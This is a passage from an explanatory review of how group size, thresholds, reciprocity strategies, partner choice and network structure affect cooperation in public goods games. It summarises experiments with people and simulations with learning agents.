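Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, compared with 67% of the groups of three. There was only one group of 39 and one of 103 at this cost, but the individual rates are based on many decisions. More than a fifth of the people in those two groups paid €5 to volunteer when the group almost certainly did not need them. They may have overestimated their chance of being decisive, or wanted to do their part.

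Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, groups with no volunteer also became rarer as group size increased. The researchers could explain this by allowing for some randomness in people's choices. A large group can do well in a volunteer's dilemma, but mostly because it has more potential volunteers than it needs, so each member has little influence over the outcome.

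A strict stag hunt succeeds only if every player turns up, so one player's choice decides the outcome only when all the others turn up. If each of the others independently turns up 90% of the time, a player is decisive in 66% of hunts in a group of five and in about one hunt in 38,000 in a group of 101.

### Stag hunts with a lower threshold

Many hunts succeed without everybody. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, give the example of lionesses in Etosha National Park in Namibia, where two hunters are too few for a cooperative hunt, three can succeed and four do better still. In their model the group plays a public goods game that pays nothing unless at least k members contribute. A contribution that meets the threshold releases the value of all k contributions, so contributing pays in a single round if

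(r/n) · [P(at least k others contribute) + k · P(exactly k − 1 others contribute)] > 1.

The smallest example is three people in a boat that needs two rowers. With r = 2.5, a person does better by rowing when each of the others rows between 46% and 88% of the time. Below that range, a rower is too likely to be alone, and above it, the other two are likely to manage without help. If people tend to switch to whichever choice does better, a population that starts below 46% stops rowing, and one that starts above 46% settles at rowing 88% of the time.

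A majority threshold lowers the multiplier r at which contributing can pay in a single round from n, the group size, to about 3.3 in a group of five, 8.8 in a group of 21 and 22 in a group of 101. If r stays at 3, contributing can't pay in any of the three groups. If the per-head return stays at 0.5 instead, contributing can pay in the two larger groups but not in the group of five. In the group of 101, cooperation then settles at about 58% if it starts above a tipping point of about 44%. Contributing can pay there even though a player is pivotal only 2% of the time, because a pivotal contribution returns 25 times its cost.

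Pacheco and colleagues also found that the threshold stops helping when the whole population is a single group and its members imitate whoever earns more. A free rider earns c more than a contributor in the same group, whether or not the group meets the threshold, so imitation spreads free riding. Learners that compare the results of their own actions can avoid this, but they still have no reason to contribute when few others do. This may partly explain why shapers struggled in the majority games that Souly and colleagues tested.

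### All-or-none play

Players can create a threshold themselves by playing all-or-none, a strategy of cooperating only if everyone cooperated or everyone defected in the last round. With two players, this is the same as win-stay lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

If one member of an all-or-none group defects, everybody defects in the next round. That round is unanimous, so everybody then cooperates again. The defector saves c(1 − r/n) and loses one round of full cooperation, worth c(r − 1). If players do not discount the future, defecting does not pay when r − 1 ≥ 1 − r/n, or equivalently

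r ≥ 2n/(n + 1).

The multiplier needed is 1.33 in a pair and 1.98 in a group of 100, so a multiplier of 2 is enough at any size. This depends on all the other members responding in full to one person's defection. A single reciprocator in a large group could not achieve a similar effect alone.

Evolution favours all-or-none play less in larger groups, even where it remains an equilibrium. Hilbe and colleagues let every strategy based on the previous round compete, with r = 2.4. The population used the 1% of strategies closest to all-or-none play over 20% of the time in groups smaller than five, but 12% of the time in groups of seven, which is still twelve times what chance would produce.

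Holding the per-head return constant gives a more favourable result. In *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) kept this return at 0.85 and considered every deterministic strategy that responds to the number of contributors in the previous round. Strategies close to all-or-none play prevailed in groups of every size from two to ten. However, at that return a contributor gave up only 15% of each contribution, so the temptation to defect was weak.

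Pinheiro and colleagues also found that all-or-none players need a critical mass to spread among unconditional defectors. A lone all-or-none player in such a group contributes every second round, because everyone defects in the round before. The defectors receive a share of each contribution and have no reason to change.

### What mistakes cost

All-or-none play recovers quickly from mistakes, but larger groups make more of them. Suppose each player does the opposite of what they intend 1% of the time. One player's act then decides what the group does next only if all the others act as they intended, much as in the earlier example of a one-bit signal. The table shows how these mistakes change the multiplier needed to deter defection.

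| Players (n) | Chance that all others act as intended | Rounds in which the group means to cooperate | Multiplier needed without mistakes | Multiplier needed with 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 97% | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 91% | 90% | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 1.98 | 3.66 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.00 | 118 |

In a group of 100, mistakes nearly double the multiplier needed, and the group still spends most of its time defecting. Mistakes also delay recovery, because one accidental contribution prevents the unanimous defection that would have restarted cooperation.

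One remedy is to relax the rule that behaviour must be unanimous. Pinheiro and colleagues found that in groups of five, when the error rate exceeded about 10%, the prevailing strategies also cooperated when behaviour was nearly unanimous. But relaxing the rule makes any one defection less likely to matter.

### Friendly rivalry

Another remedy is to keep better records. Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, designed a strategy that cooperates fully with copies of itself when mistakes are rare, and never lets any co-player earn more than it does in the long run. It has five rules:

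- Cooperate if everyone cooperated in the last round.
- Accept punishment by cooperating if nobody has defected more often than you since the last round of full cooperation.
- Punish by defecting if somebody has defected more often than you since then.
- Help cooperation recover if it has lapsed for longer than you can remember, by cooperating after a round in which all but one player did.
- Defect in all other cases.

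(The first three rules apply only while the players' totals of remembered defections differ by less than n.)

Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie all follow these rules and Alice defects by mistake. In the next round Bob and Charlie defect while Alice cooperates. Each of them has now defected once, so all three cooperate again. Under all-or-none play Alice would have defected along with the others and kept what she gained from her mistake.

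The strategy is an equilibrium for any multiplier between 1 and n if players do not discount the future. When everyone else uses it, a player who deviates cannot earn more than any other player. The group's average cannot exceed the payoff from full cooperation, so the deviator's payoff cannot either.

The strategy's drawback is that it has to remember the last 2n − 1 rounds, which is five rounds for three players and 199 for 100. It needs this many because a group stuck in full defection escapes only when n − 1 players cooperate by mistake in the same round. For cooperation to last longer than defection, it has to survive n − 1 mistakes, which can be spread over alternate rounds. Any strategy with both of the properties Murase and Baek wanted must remember at least n rounds.

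Murase and Baek point out that a player mostly needs to know the last round and how much the players' total defections differ, which is easier to remember than the full history. But the player must still keep a separate record for each member, while all-or-none play requires only the number of contributors.

With a mistake rate of 0.01%, groups using the strategy cooperated fully 99.9% of the time with two players, 99.7% with three and 97.8% with four, averaged over an extremely long run. At the same mistake rate, a group of four that falls into full defection stays there for about 250 billion rounds on average. Murase and Baek acknowledge that a realistic mistake rate could limit the size of group in which the strategy works.

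A lone friendly rival gets a stronger guarantee than a player using proportional tit-for-tat, who matches the others' average payoff but may earn much less than a particular defector. The friendly rival secures this guarantee mainly by withholding cooperation. In groups of three and four, it behaved much like an unconditional defector against co-players with randomly chosen strategies. The guarantee protects the player but gives the others little reason to cooperate.

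### Which thresholds can spread

Strict reciprocators do well only once they are common. Relatedness helps them more than the earlier calculation suggests. That calculation assumed independent draws, but copies of a rare strategy cluster when families stay in the same group for generations.

In *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, Schonmann and Boyd (2016) model cooperators who contribute in the first round and continue as long as at least a share θ of the group contributes. When cooperators are rare and average relatedness is R, the chance that a cooperator's group meets this threshold is about (1 − θ)^λ, where λ = 1/R − 1. With a relatedness of 0.07 and a threshold of 20%, the chance is about one in 19. If each member of a group of 100 instead shared the strategy independently with probability 0.07, it would be roughly one in 19,000.

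Rare cooperators spread if the number of rounds is greater than

(loss/gain) · [1/(1 − θ)^λ − 1].

The loss is what a cooperator gives up in a round when hardly anyone else cooperates, and the gain is what a cooperator receives in a round when the group just meets the requirement. Schonmann and Boyd reduce the gain if neighbours compete for the same limited resources, and in some cases strong local competition prevents cooperation from spreading however long the game lasts. If the loss and the gain are equal, the number of rounds required at a relatedness of 0.07 is as follows:

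| Share of cooperators required (θ) | Rounds required |
|---|---|
| 20% | 18 |
| 25% | 45 |
| 40% | 887 |
| 50% | 10,015 |

When the strategy requires only 10% of players to cooperate, cooperators can spread even at a relatedness of 0.02 if the game lasts about 174 rounds. When it requires 90%, the game would have to last about ten million rounds for cooperators to spread among first cousins. The formula assumes large groups and depends on the required share of cooperators rather than the number of players.

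The undemanding strategies that spread most easily also give each member the least influence, because the group can usually spare one contributor. Schonmann and Boyd expect that only a minority will end up contributing in such populations, just as a minority of listeners fund American public radio. They think near-universal cooperation, such as Turkana men's participation in warfare, is more likely to depend on a few people who punish defectors once enough others are willing to join them.

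### One player or a coordinated set

In an all-or-none group, any member can interrupt cooperation by defecting but cannot make a group of defectors cooperate. The threat that deters the others from defecting does not depend on that member either. If one member of a large all-or-none group began to contribute unconditionally, the rest would still stop contributing after a defection, so each of them would still have good reason not to defect.

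With a threshold good, several players who act together have far more influence than the same number acting separately. Suppose 51 of 101 players must contribute. The table shows how often a set of players who all contribute or all withhold would decide the outcome.

| Players in the set | Others contribute with probability 0.5 | Others contribute with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.001% |
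| 5 | 39% | Below 0.1% |
| 10 | 71% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 97% | 7% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 58% |
| 51 | 100% | 100% |

When the group is close to the threshold, a set needs only about √n members to decide the outcome most of the time. A set of ten does so about 70% of the time in a group of 101, and a set of 100 does so about as often in a group of 10,001. In a linear game, an alliance has to grow in proportion to the group. If the set in a threshold game sees a defection and withholds its contributions, the defector stands to lose most of the benefit, but so does everyone else, including the set's own members.

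When the others contribute only 30% of the time, the set of players must include nearly a third of the group to have an even chance of deciding the outcome. A lone player then has practically no influence, even though this is when the group most needs someone to change the others' behaviour.

The set of contributors also has to form. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2015) describes how members of many species, from bacteria to humans, signal for a quorum when a joint effort needs a minimum number of participants. In Boczoń and colleagues' experiment, messages led almost everyone in groups of four to cooperate in the first round. A player who can persuade others to join may have considerable influence, but it comes from organising them, not from the player's own contribution.

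## Choosing partners and answering individuals

A member of a public goods group can answer a defector only by contributing less, which also hurts the cooperators. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* gives this as the reason that cooperation can last between two people but tends to decline among three or more. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory likewise favours sanctions that fall on one person. Group members can often impose such sanctions because they also deal with one another one-on-one. For example, neighbours who share a road may also lend each other tools, and can stop lending to someone who never helps with road repairs.

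### What a lost partner costs

In *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), each player has 20 units per round to keep or contribute to a pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Each player can also pay 4 units to give 12 to a particular co-player, so two players who reward each other every round each gain a net 8 units per round.

The table compares two responses to one player who stops contributing to the pool. The multiplier stays fixed at 1.6 as the group grows, and all amounts are per round.

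| Players (n) | Defector's gain | Loss if one other member stops contributing | Members who must stop to cancel the gain | Loss if one partner ends the relationship | Partners who must leave to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 | 18.4 | 1.6 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 40 | 19.2 | 0.8 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| 100 | 19.7 | 0.3 | 62 | 8 | 3 |

In a group of four, losing a partner reduces a defector's payoff as much as losing one member's contribution does. In a group of 100, losing a partner reduces it 25 times as much, and three partners can deter a defection that would otherwise take 62 members to deter.

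The comparison favors the public response because it assumes that a member stops contributing. A member who follows the group's average would cut back by only a thirty-ninth after one defection in a group of 40, which lowers the defector's payoff by about 0.02. In a private relationship, the same person can match the defection in full.

If the per-head return stays at 0.4 instead, a withheld contribution costs the defector 8 at every group size. But it also costs every bystander 8, or 784 in total in a group of 100, whereas ending a private relationship affects only the two people in it.

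### Rewards alongside a public good

Rand and colleagues tested these payoffs on 192 people in groups of four. The groups played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and after each round everyone saw what each member had contributed. The control groups did nothing else. In the other groups, members could then respond to each co-player separately. Some groups could pay 4 units to take 12 from a co-player, some could pay 4 to give a co-player 12, and some could do either.

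| Responses available | Groups | Groups that reached full contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 |
| Punishment | 10 | 8 |
| Reward | 11 | 8 |
| Both | 11 | 9 |

Average contributions fell in the control groups, held steady with punishment alone and rose in both conditions with rewards. The lowest-earning group with rewards alone earned more than the highest-earning group with punishment alone. This is partly due to the design, in which every reward creates 8 new units and every punishment destroys 16. Payoffs as a share of the maximum possible did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

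People mostly based their rewards on contributions. In the reward-only groups, only those who gave at least 16 of their 20 units were more likely than not to receive a reward from a co-player. Among groups that could both reward and punish, those that rewarded high contributors more reliably also contributed more, while readiness to punish low contributors was not significantly related to contributions. The link between rewarding and contributing is a correlation, but it held after Rand and colleagues controlled for each group's first-round contributions.

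In the one reward-only group where public contributions failed, three of the six pairs kept rewarding each other. Private cooperation supports a public good only if people make it depend on their partners' public contributions.

The effect of rewards may also depend on whether people can opt out. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (Bravo and Squazzoni, 2013) reports that in a modified public goods game, punishment raised cooperation more than rewards did when each was used alone, but rewards had the stronger effect when participation was voluntary.

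*Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016) tested whether private responses still work in groups much larger than four. Its groups averaged 39 people, who sat on a virtual ring and played a prisoner's dilemma with their two fixed neighbours after each round of the public goods game. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the public good. Low contributors then gave more if both neighbours had defected against them, so the responses of two of the roughly 38 other members were enough to change what a person contributed.

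### Reputation in groups of 4, 20 and 40

Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020) varied group size directly in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*. A good reputation could be more valuable in a larger group, because more people compete to be chosen as partners, or less valuable, because it is harder to keep track of who did what.

In their main experiment, they analysed decisions by 1,132 Americans recruited online. Each participant was in a group of 4, 20 or 40 and chose once whether to keep 20 tokens or contribute them all, again with a multiplier of 1.6. The more tokens participants had, the better their chance of winning a $2 bonus. A third of them decided anonymously. Another third knew that some or all members would see their decision and then choose partners for a second task, and that anyone not chosen would miss it. The rest knew that members could spend one token to take three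 from somebody else.

Across all group sizes, partner choice multiplied the odds of contributing by 2.28, and punishment multiplied them by 1.70. Wu and colleagues found no significant evidence that either effect depended on group size and concluded that both mechanisms work in groups of any size. The table gives approximate cooperation rates, recalculated from their regression results.

| Condition | 4 players | 20 players | 40 players |
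|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 66% | 63% | 66% |
| Reputation and partner choice | 85% | 75% | 83% |
| Punishment | 84% | 71% | 73% |

The evidence for partner choice is fairly good, since it raised cooperation by about 17 percentage points even in groups of 40. Punishment raised cooperation by about 18 points in groups of four but only 7 in groups of 40. The difference between group sizes was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), so it is unclear from this experiment whether punishment weakens in larger groups.

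The design also made choosing a partner unusually easy. In the second task, participants picked from three other members regardless of group size, so nobody had to search through 39 records. Participants also decided only once, so the results show how people behave when they expect others to judge them, but not how they react to being rejected.

### Learning whom to play with

Learning agents can also come to cooperate when they choose their partners. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) showed this with Q-learning agents trained only on their own reward. In each round, every agent saw what each of the others had done in its last game, then picked one of them for a prisoner's dilemma. The chosen agent could not refuse, and a popular agent could play many games in a round. Each player earned 3 for mutual cooperation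 and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 4 and its partner 0.

With random partners, the agents learned to defect every time. With partner choice, they also began by defecting, but then learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, at first mainly to exploit them. Cooperators therefore played more games, some of them with other cooperators, so cooperating became advantageous. Agents next learned to defect against partners that had just defected. After about 15,000 training episodes, most of them played tit-for-tat and most games ended in mutual cooperation.

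The result depended on how often agents tried random actions. Agents that did so too rarely never reached cooperation, even in twice as many episodes, while those that did so too often reached it sooner but cooperated less.

Later work let agents learn when to leave a partner. In the simulations in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024), agents discovered both tit-for-tat and Out-for-Tat, a rule that keeps a pair together only if both cooperated. In *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), agents that knew nothing about new partners learned to stay with them at first whatever happened, and to use Out-for-Tat later.

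### Why variety matters

In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), Russell, Leung and Turrini worked out mathematically why leaving partners who defect can teach others to cooperate. Their agents learn by policy gradient, like the naive learners described earlier.

A player in their model receives b whenever its partner cooperates, and gives up c by cooperating itself. Within an episode, each agent cooperates with a fixed probability and never reacts to what its partner did. Any incentive to cooperate must therefore come from changes of partner. The researchers compared four rules:

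| Rule | When a pair stays together |
|---|---|
| Out-for-Tat | Only if both cooperated |
| Reverse Out-for-Tat | Only if both defected |
| Always stay | Always |
| Always switch | Never |

Suppose half the population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and an episode lasts two rounds. Under Out-for-Tat, an agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who cooperates 50% of the time on average. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated, and these partners mostly come from the cooperative half. Its second-round partner therefore cooperates 66% of the time on average.

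The difference, 0.16, is the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. Russell and colleagues showed that this holds for any population, so cooperating in the first round is worth b times the variance in the second. Since cooperating costs c in each round, the total incentive over two rounds is

b · Var − 2c.

With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the values they used in their simulations, this population has an incentive of 0.28, and its members drift towards cooperation. If everyone instead cooperated half the time, a new partner would be no different from the old one, so the variance would be zero, the incentive would be −0.2, and the agents would drift towards defection.

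Reverse Out-for-Tat creates exactly the same incentive over two rounds. A defector risks staying paired with another defector, while a cooperator is always re-paired at random. If pairs always stay together or always separate, an agent's choice doesn't affect whom it is paired with next. Russell and colleagues proved that in both cases the average learning dynamics lead to full defection.

The variance of a set of probabilities cannot exceed one quarter, so over two rounds b must exceed 8c for cooperation to be worthwhile. Russell and colleagues state a looser requirement, b > 4c. Longer episodes require less variance because an agent can keep a good partner for longer. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the variance must exceed 0.067 in two-round episodes but only about 0.037 in ten-round ones.

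The incentive to cooperate also weakens as agents become more cooperative, because they become more alike and a defector who loses one good partner soon meets another. Russell and colleagues proved that if a population starts with enough variety, the average dynamics raise cooperation but stop short of making everyone cooperate.

Individual agents do not follow the average exactly, because each learns from the partners and outcomes it happens to get. This randomness pushes agents apart, but it fades as an agent approaches full cooperation or full defection, since an agent that nearly always does the same thing has little chance to learn about the alternative. In the long run, the researchers expect agents to gather in two clusters, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. More than one such outcome is mathematically possible, so the size of each cluster can depend on where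 the population starts.

Their simulations, with 1,000 agents and 30 runs, agreed with this. Both versions of Out-for-Tat produced a cooperating and a defecting cluster, while defection took over under the other two rules. The main simulations began with a variance of 0.05, slightly too low for cooperation to be advantageous on average, so random differences in learning probably helped the cooperating cluster to form. In another test, every agent started with a 50% chance of cooperating. A higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, was then enough to create the variety needed for cooperation.

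The dilemma in these simulations was mild, since cooperating gave a partner 30 times what the cooperator gave up. All pairs followed the same rule for separating, so the study did not measure one agent's influence. If only one agent left defectors, it would give its current partner a strong reason to cooperate but would not affect anyone else in this way. With random matching in a population of 1,000, any particular learner would meet that agent in about one of every 1,000 new pairings.

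### When leaving is a real threat

Leaving a defector punishes them only if they cannot easily replace the lost partner. In the example where each partner gives up 4 to provide the other with 12, two loyal partners each earn 8 a round. Someone who gives nothing and finds a new partner to exploit every round earns 12. If the defector has to spend one round alone after each partner, their average falls to 6, and loyalty earns more.

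Defectors can probably find new victims more easily in a large population, so the threat of leaving may weaken as the population grows, even though every game has only two players. According to *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, earlier research suggests that partner choice can benefit either cooperators or defectors, depending on population structure, the rules for choosing partners, and the penalties for rejected offers or for not playing.

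Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, found that the option to end a partnership favours cooperation when the payoff from living alone is neither too high nor too low. If it is too high, losing a partner is hardly a punishment. In the example, a cheat who earns more than 4 in each round alone does better than a loyal partner. If it is too low, the wronged partner may be worse off leaving than staying.

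The option to leave also protects defectors, who can walk away before a partner retaliates. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, studied this in a model where new partners know nothing about each other's past. More cooperation still evolved than when players could not leave, partly because cooperators stay together and so meet each other more often than they would by chance.

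To choose partners before playing, people need some record of what each candidate has done. Rand and colleagues let players keep the same identifying number throughout, and rewarding became more common over time. The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment that reshuffled the numbers every round, in which rewarding declined.

A record of past behavior is not enough to sustain cooperation if agents misread it. *CoopEval* (2026) found that reputation sustained cooperation among language models significantly less well than repeated play with the same partner. The models even cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history. A record that also showed whom those agents had dealt with did slightly worse than a simpler one.

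### Who pays for the response

A person who makes a targeted response usually loses something by it. Ending a relationship worth 8 units a round to each partner takes 8 units a round from both. If this persuades the defector to contribute to the public good again, the person who left gets back only a share of that contribution. With a multiplier of 1.6, the share is 8 units in a group of four, 0.8 in a group of 40 and 0.32 in a group of 100. Making up for each round apart therefore takes one round of restored contributions in the group of four, ten in the group of 40 and 25 in the group of 100. The defector would lose just as much in a large group, but a self-interested member has much less reason to carry out the threat for the sake of the public good.

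Withholding a reward for one round is cheaper than outright punishment, and it saves the giver 4 units if the other person does not retaliate. Rand and colleagues suggest that it may also damage a relationship less.

Punishing defectors can also hurt a player's reputation. The agents in Anastassacos and colleagues' simulations saw only one past action, so a tit-for-tat player that had just defected against a defector looked like a defector itself, and others were less likely to choose it. Midway through training, agents that always cooperated earned more than tit-for-tat players, although they relied on those players to limit defection.

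Players who can choose whom to help can avoid helping defectors without harming their own reputations. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, compared two models in which players help those with a good record of helping. When chance decided whom a player could help, refusing a defector damaged the player's own record, and cooperation rose and fell in cycles. When players could choose anyone in their group, they could help someone more deserving than a defector, and cooperation was almost complete.

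All of this is possible even when a group can't exclude defectors from the public good. Rand and colleagues give the example of a man who resents his neighbour's gas-guzzling car and is extra helpful to another neighbour who has bought a cleaner one. He can choose whom to help even though he can't stop the first neighbour from breathing the same air. This gives him influence only over people who value his help, so a driver who gets all the help he needs from other owners of gas-guzzling cars has little to lose.

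## Interacting only with neighbours

Many people deal with only a few others, whom they can't choose. A farmer's drains mostly affect the adjoining fields, and smoke from a chimney mostly reaches the surrounding streets. Even in a large population, each person responds to the same few neighbours year after year, so each neighbour gets a much larger share of that response than a member of a large group would.

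### Influence on a ring

As a worked example (not a published result), suppose 101 players sit in a ring. Each responds to the average of its two neighbours, as in the linear response model, with β = 0.8. One player then switches permanently from defecting to cooperating.

If the effect shrinks by a factor λ with each step around the ring, then

λ = β(1 + λ²)/2,

because each player has one neighbour a step closer to the source and one a step further away. At β = 0.8 the solution is λ = 0.5, so the effect halves with each step.

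| Steps from the player | Increase in cooperation on the ring | Increase in a fully mixed group of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Everyone combined | 2.00 | 3.85 |

On the ring, the player has more influence over the eight people within four steps and less over the other 92. The combined effect is smaller because the two immediate neighbours direct half of their response back at the player who started the change, and that player is already cooperating fully.

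How far the effect travels depends on β. Each step retains 27% of it at β = 0.5 and 72% at β = 0.95.

Concentrating interaction among a few neighbours gives each of them more influence. If each contribution of 1 becomes 2, split equally among the contributor and two neighbours, the net cost of contributing is 1/3. A neighbour whose probability of contributing rises by 0.5 in response returns an average of 1/3 per round. One responsive neighbour is therefore just enough for a patient player to break even, provided the players beyond that neighbour respond too.

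In a mixed group of 101 with the same multiplier, all 100 co-players together return only 0.08, against a net cost of 0.98. Most of the difference from the ring comes from the per-head return, which is 2/3 on the ring and 0.02 in the mixed group. If the per-head return in the mixed group were also 2/3, the 100 co-players would together return 2.56, more than the two neighbours on the ring do. But one co-player's responsiveness would account for only 0.12 of that, compared with 0.33 for one neighbour on the ring.

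### How far influence travels among people

In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Suri and Watts (2010) looked for this kind of spreading influence among people. They ran 113 online experiments, each on a network with 24 positions. Every player had the same five neighbours for ten rounds and shared each contribution equally with them. The experiments used five networks, ranging from four separate groups of six to a random network in which a player's neighbours were rarely connected to one another.

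The shape of the network had no significant effect on average contributions. This is surprising if people cooperate conditionally, since members of a close-knit group can reinforce one another's cooperation. To find out why, Suri and Watts added four artificial players to the network who always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People cut their contributions for a selfish neighbour as readily as they raised them for a generous one, so a close-knit group can reinforce defection just as well as cooperation.

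The generous players raised contributions only among their direct neighbours, although an earlier study had claimed that cooperation spreads three steps through a network. The linear response model suggests that an effect at two steps would be easy to miss. If each player has five neighbours who mostly don't interact with one another, and β is 0.8, a direct neighbour shifts by about 0.18 times as much as the first player, and a neighbour's neighbour by only 0.03 times as much.

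Nobody appears to have published a similar measurement for learning agents. An experimenter could make one by forcing a single agent to cooperate and recording how much the other agents' behaviour changes at each distance from it.

### Clusters of cooperators

Most of the theory of cooperation on networks concerns a different effect, that cooperators do better when they live next to one another. The best-known result comes from *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006). In its model, each individual has k neighbours and either always cooperates or always defects. For each neighbour, a cooperator gives up c so that the neighbour receives b. At each step a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap with a copy of themselves. Neighbours with higher payoffs are more likely to win.

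Selection favours cooperation in this model if a lone cooperator is more likely to take over the population than it would be if payoffs made no difference. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that this happens when

b/c > k.

When a cooperator and a defector compete for the same gap, the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour, which gives it an extra b. It also loses c for each of its k neighbours, so it has the higher payoff if b is greater than kc.

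The rule is an approximation for populations much larger than k, in which payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction. It depends heavily on how strategies spread. If individuals imitate successful neighbours but may also keep their own strategy, the condition becomes b/c > k + 2. If a successful individual reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, because the competing cooperator and defector are next to each other and the defector benefits from the cooperator's help.

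Later work has extended the rule. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, replaced k with an "effective degree" for networks in which some ties are stronger than others. Someone with many acquaintances but few close ties may count as having few neighbours. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* reports that the required ratio falls below the average number of neighbours if better-connected individuals change strategy less often. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, studied games among more than two players. Their approximations suggest that networks promote a large class of cooperative behaviours better than populations without spatial structure.

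None of this gives an individual influence over its neighbours in the basic model, because each one cooperates or defects regardless of what the others do. An individual that learned from its own rewards would learn to defect, even if b/c were well above k, because cooperating would lose it c per partner and bring nothing back.

Clustering does not necessarily make a population better off. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) placed 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. The cooperators produced a resource that everyone nearby consumed. Agents could not change type, but they used Q-learning to decide whether to stay or move to an adjacent patch.

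When only the cooperators learned, they gathered around the richest patches, but they had no power to make a defector contribute. Their clustering, measured as the variance in the number of cooperators per patch divided by the mean, rose to 24.7, compared with about 1 for random placement. Total welfare was 1,759, compared with 2,199 when everyone moved at random, because crowding costs more than doubled while the benefit from the resource hardly changed. Charging agents during training for the crowding they imposed on others raised welfare to 2,038.

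### Reciprocity between neighbours

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007) combined the two effects in *Direct reciprocity on graphs*. Their cooperators play tit-for-tat with each neighbour separately, so a cooperator can stop helping a defector but keep helping everyone else. The table shows the lowest benefit-to-cost ratio at which selection favours a lone reciprocator among defectors, when neighbours compete to replace an individual who has died.

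| Probability of another round | 3 neighbours | 10 neighbours | 100 neighbours | Well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 7.21 | 21.72 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 3.83 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.33 |

In the top row, pairs rarely play more than once, so reciprocity has little effect and cooperation depends mainly on clustering. In this case, the number of neighbours matters a lot. In the bottom row, pairs play ten rounds on average, and a reciprocator needs only a slightly higher ratio with 100 neighbours than with three.

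The number of neighbours matters again if players with more partners make more mistakes. They might, because a player who responds to each partner individually has to keep track of each one. Ohtsuki and Nowak considered a case in which the error rate reaches 25% with ten partners and approaches 50% as the number grows. The required ratio is then 1.29 with three neighbours and 23.5 with 100, even if the game never ends.

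### Learning agents on a network

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, used agents that learn instead of strategies that evolve. They placed 32 deep Q-learning agents, which use neural networks to estimate the value of each move, on 100 networks of each of three types. In each round, every agent played a prisoner's dilemma with a randomly chosen neighbour and saw only that neighbour's last move beforehand.

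More connections led to more defection. In networks where each pair of agents had the same chance of being linked, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once that chance exceeded 0.2, which gives each agent about six neighbours. Son and colleagues compare a larger neighbourhood to a lower discount factor, because an agent with more neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy twice in a row.

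A simple calculation fits this fairly well. If only one of an agent's k neighbours retaliates against defectors, an agent that defects meets the retaliator in the next round with probability 1/k. The benefit of a partner's cooperation was five times the cost of cooperating, and the discount factor was 0.99, so the expected loss from retaliation exceeds the saving from defecting only if the agent has four neighbours or fewer.

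Outcomes varied even when the average number of neighbours stayed the same. In one type of network, agents always had four neighbours on average, but the researchers randomly rewired some of the links to create shortcuts. Runs with shorter paths between agents tended to end in more mutual defection. Son and colleagues think defection spread faster through the shortcuts, but they inferred this from the final outcomes and did not trace how one agent's change affected others.

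In a separate experiment with partner choice, mutual cooperation fell below 30% when agents were given their opponent's identity in addition to its last move. Cooperators attracted several exploiters and had to learn to retaliate against each of them, while a defector only had to learn to exploit one victim. Mutual cooperation rose above 50% again when agents had a record of five or ten past moves.

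### One strategy for many partners

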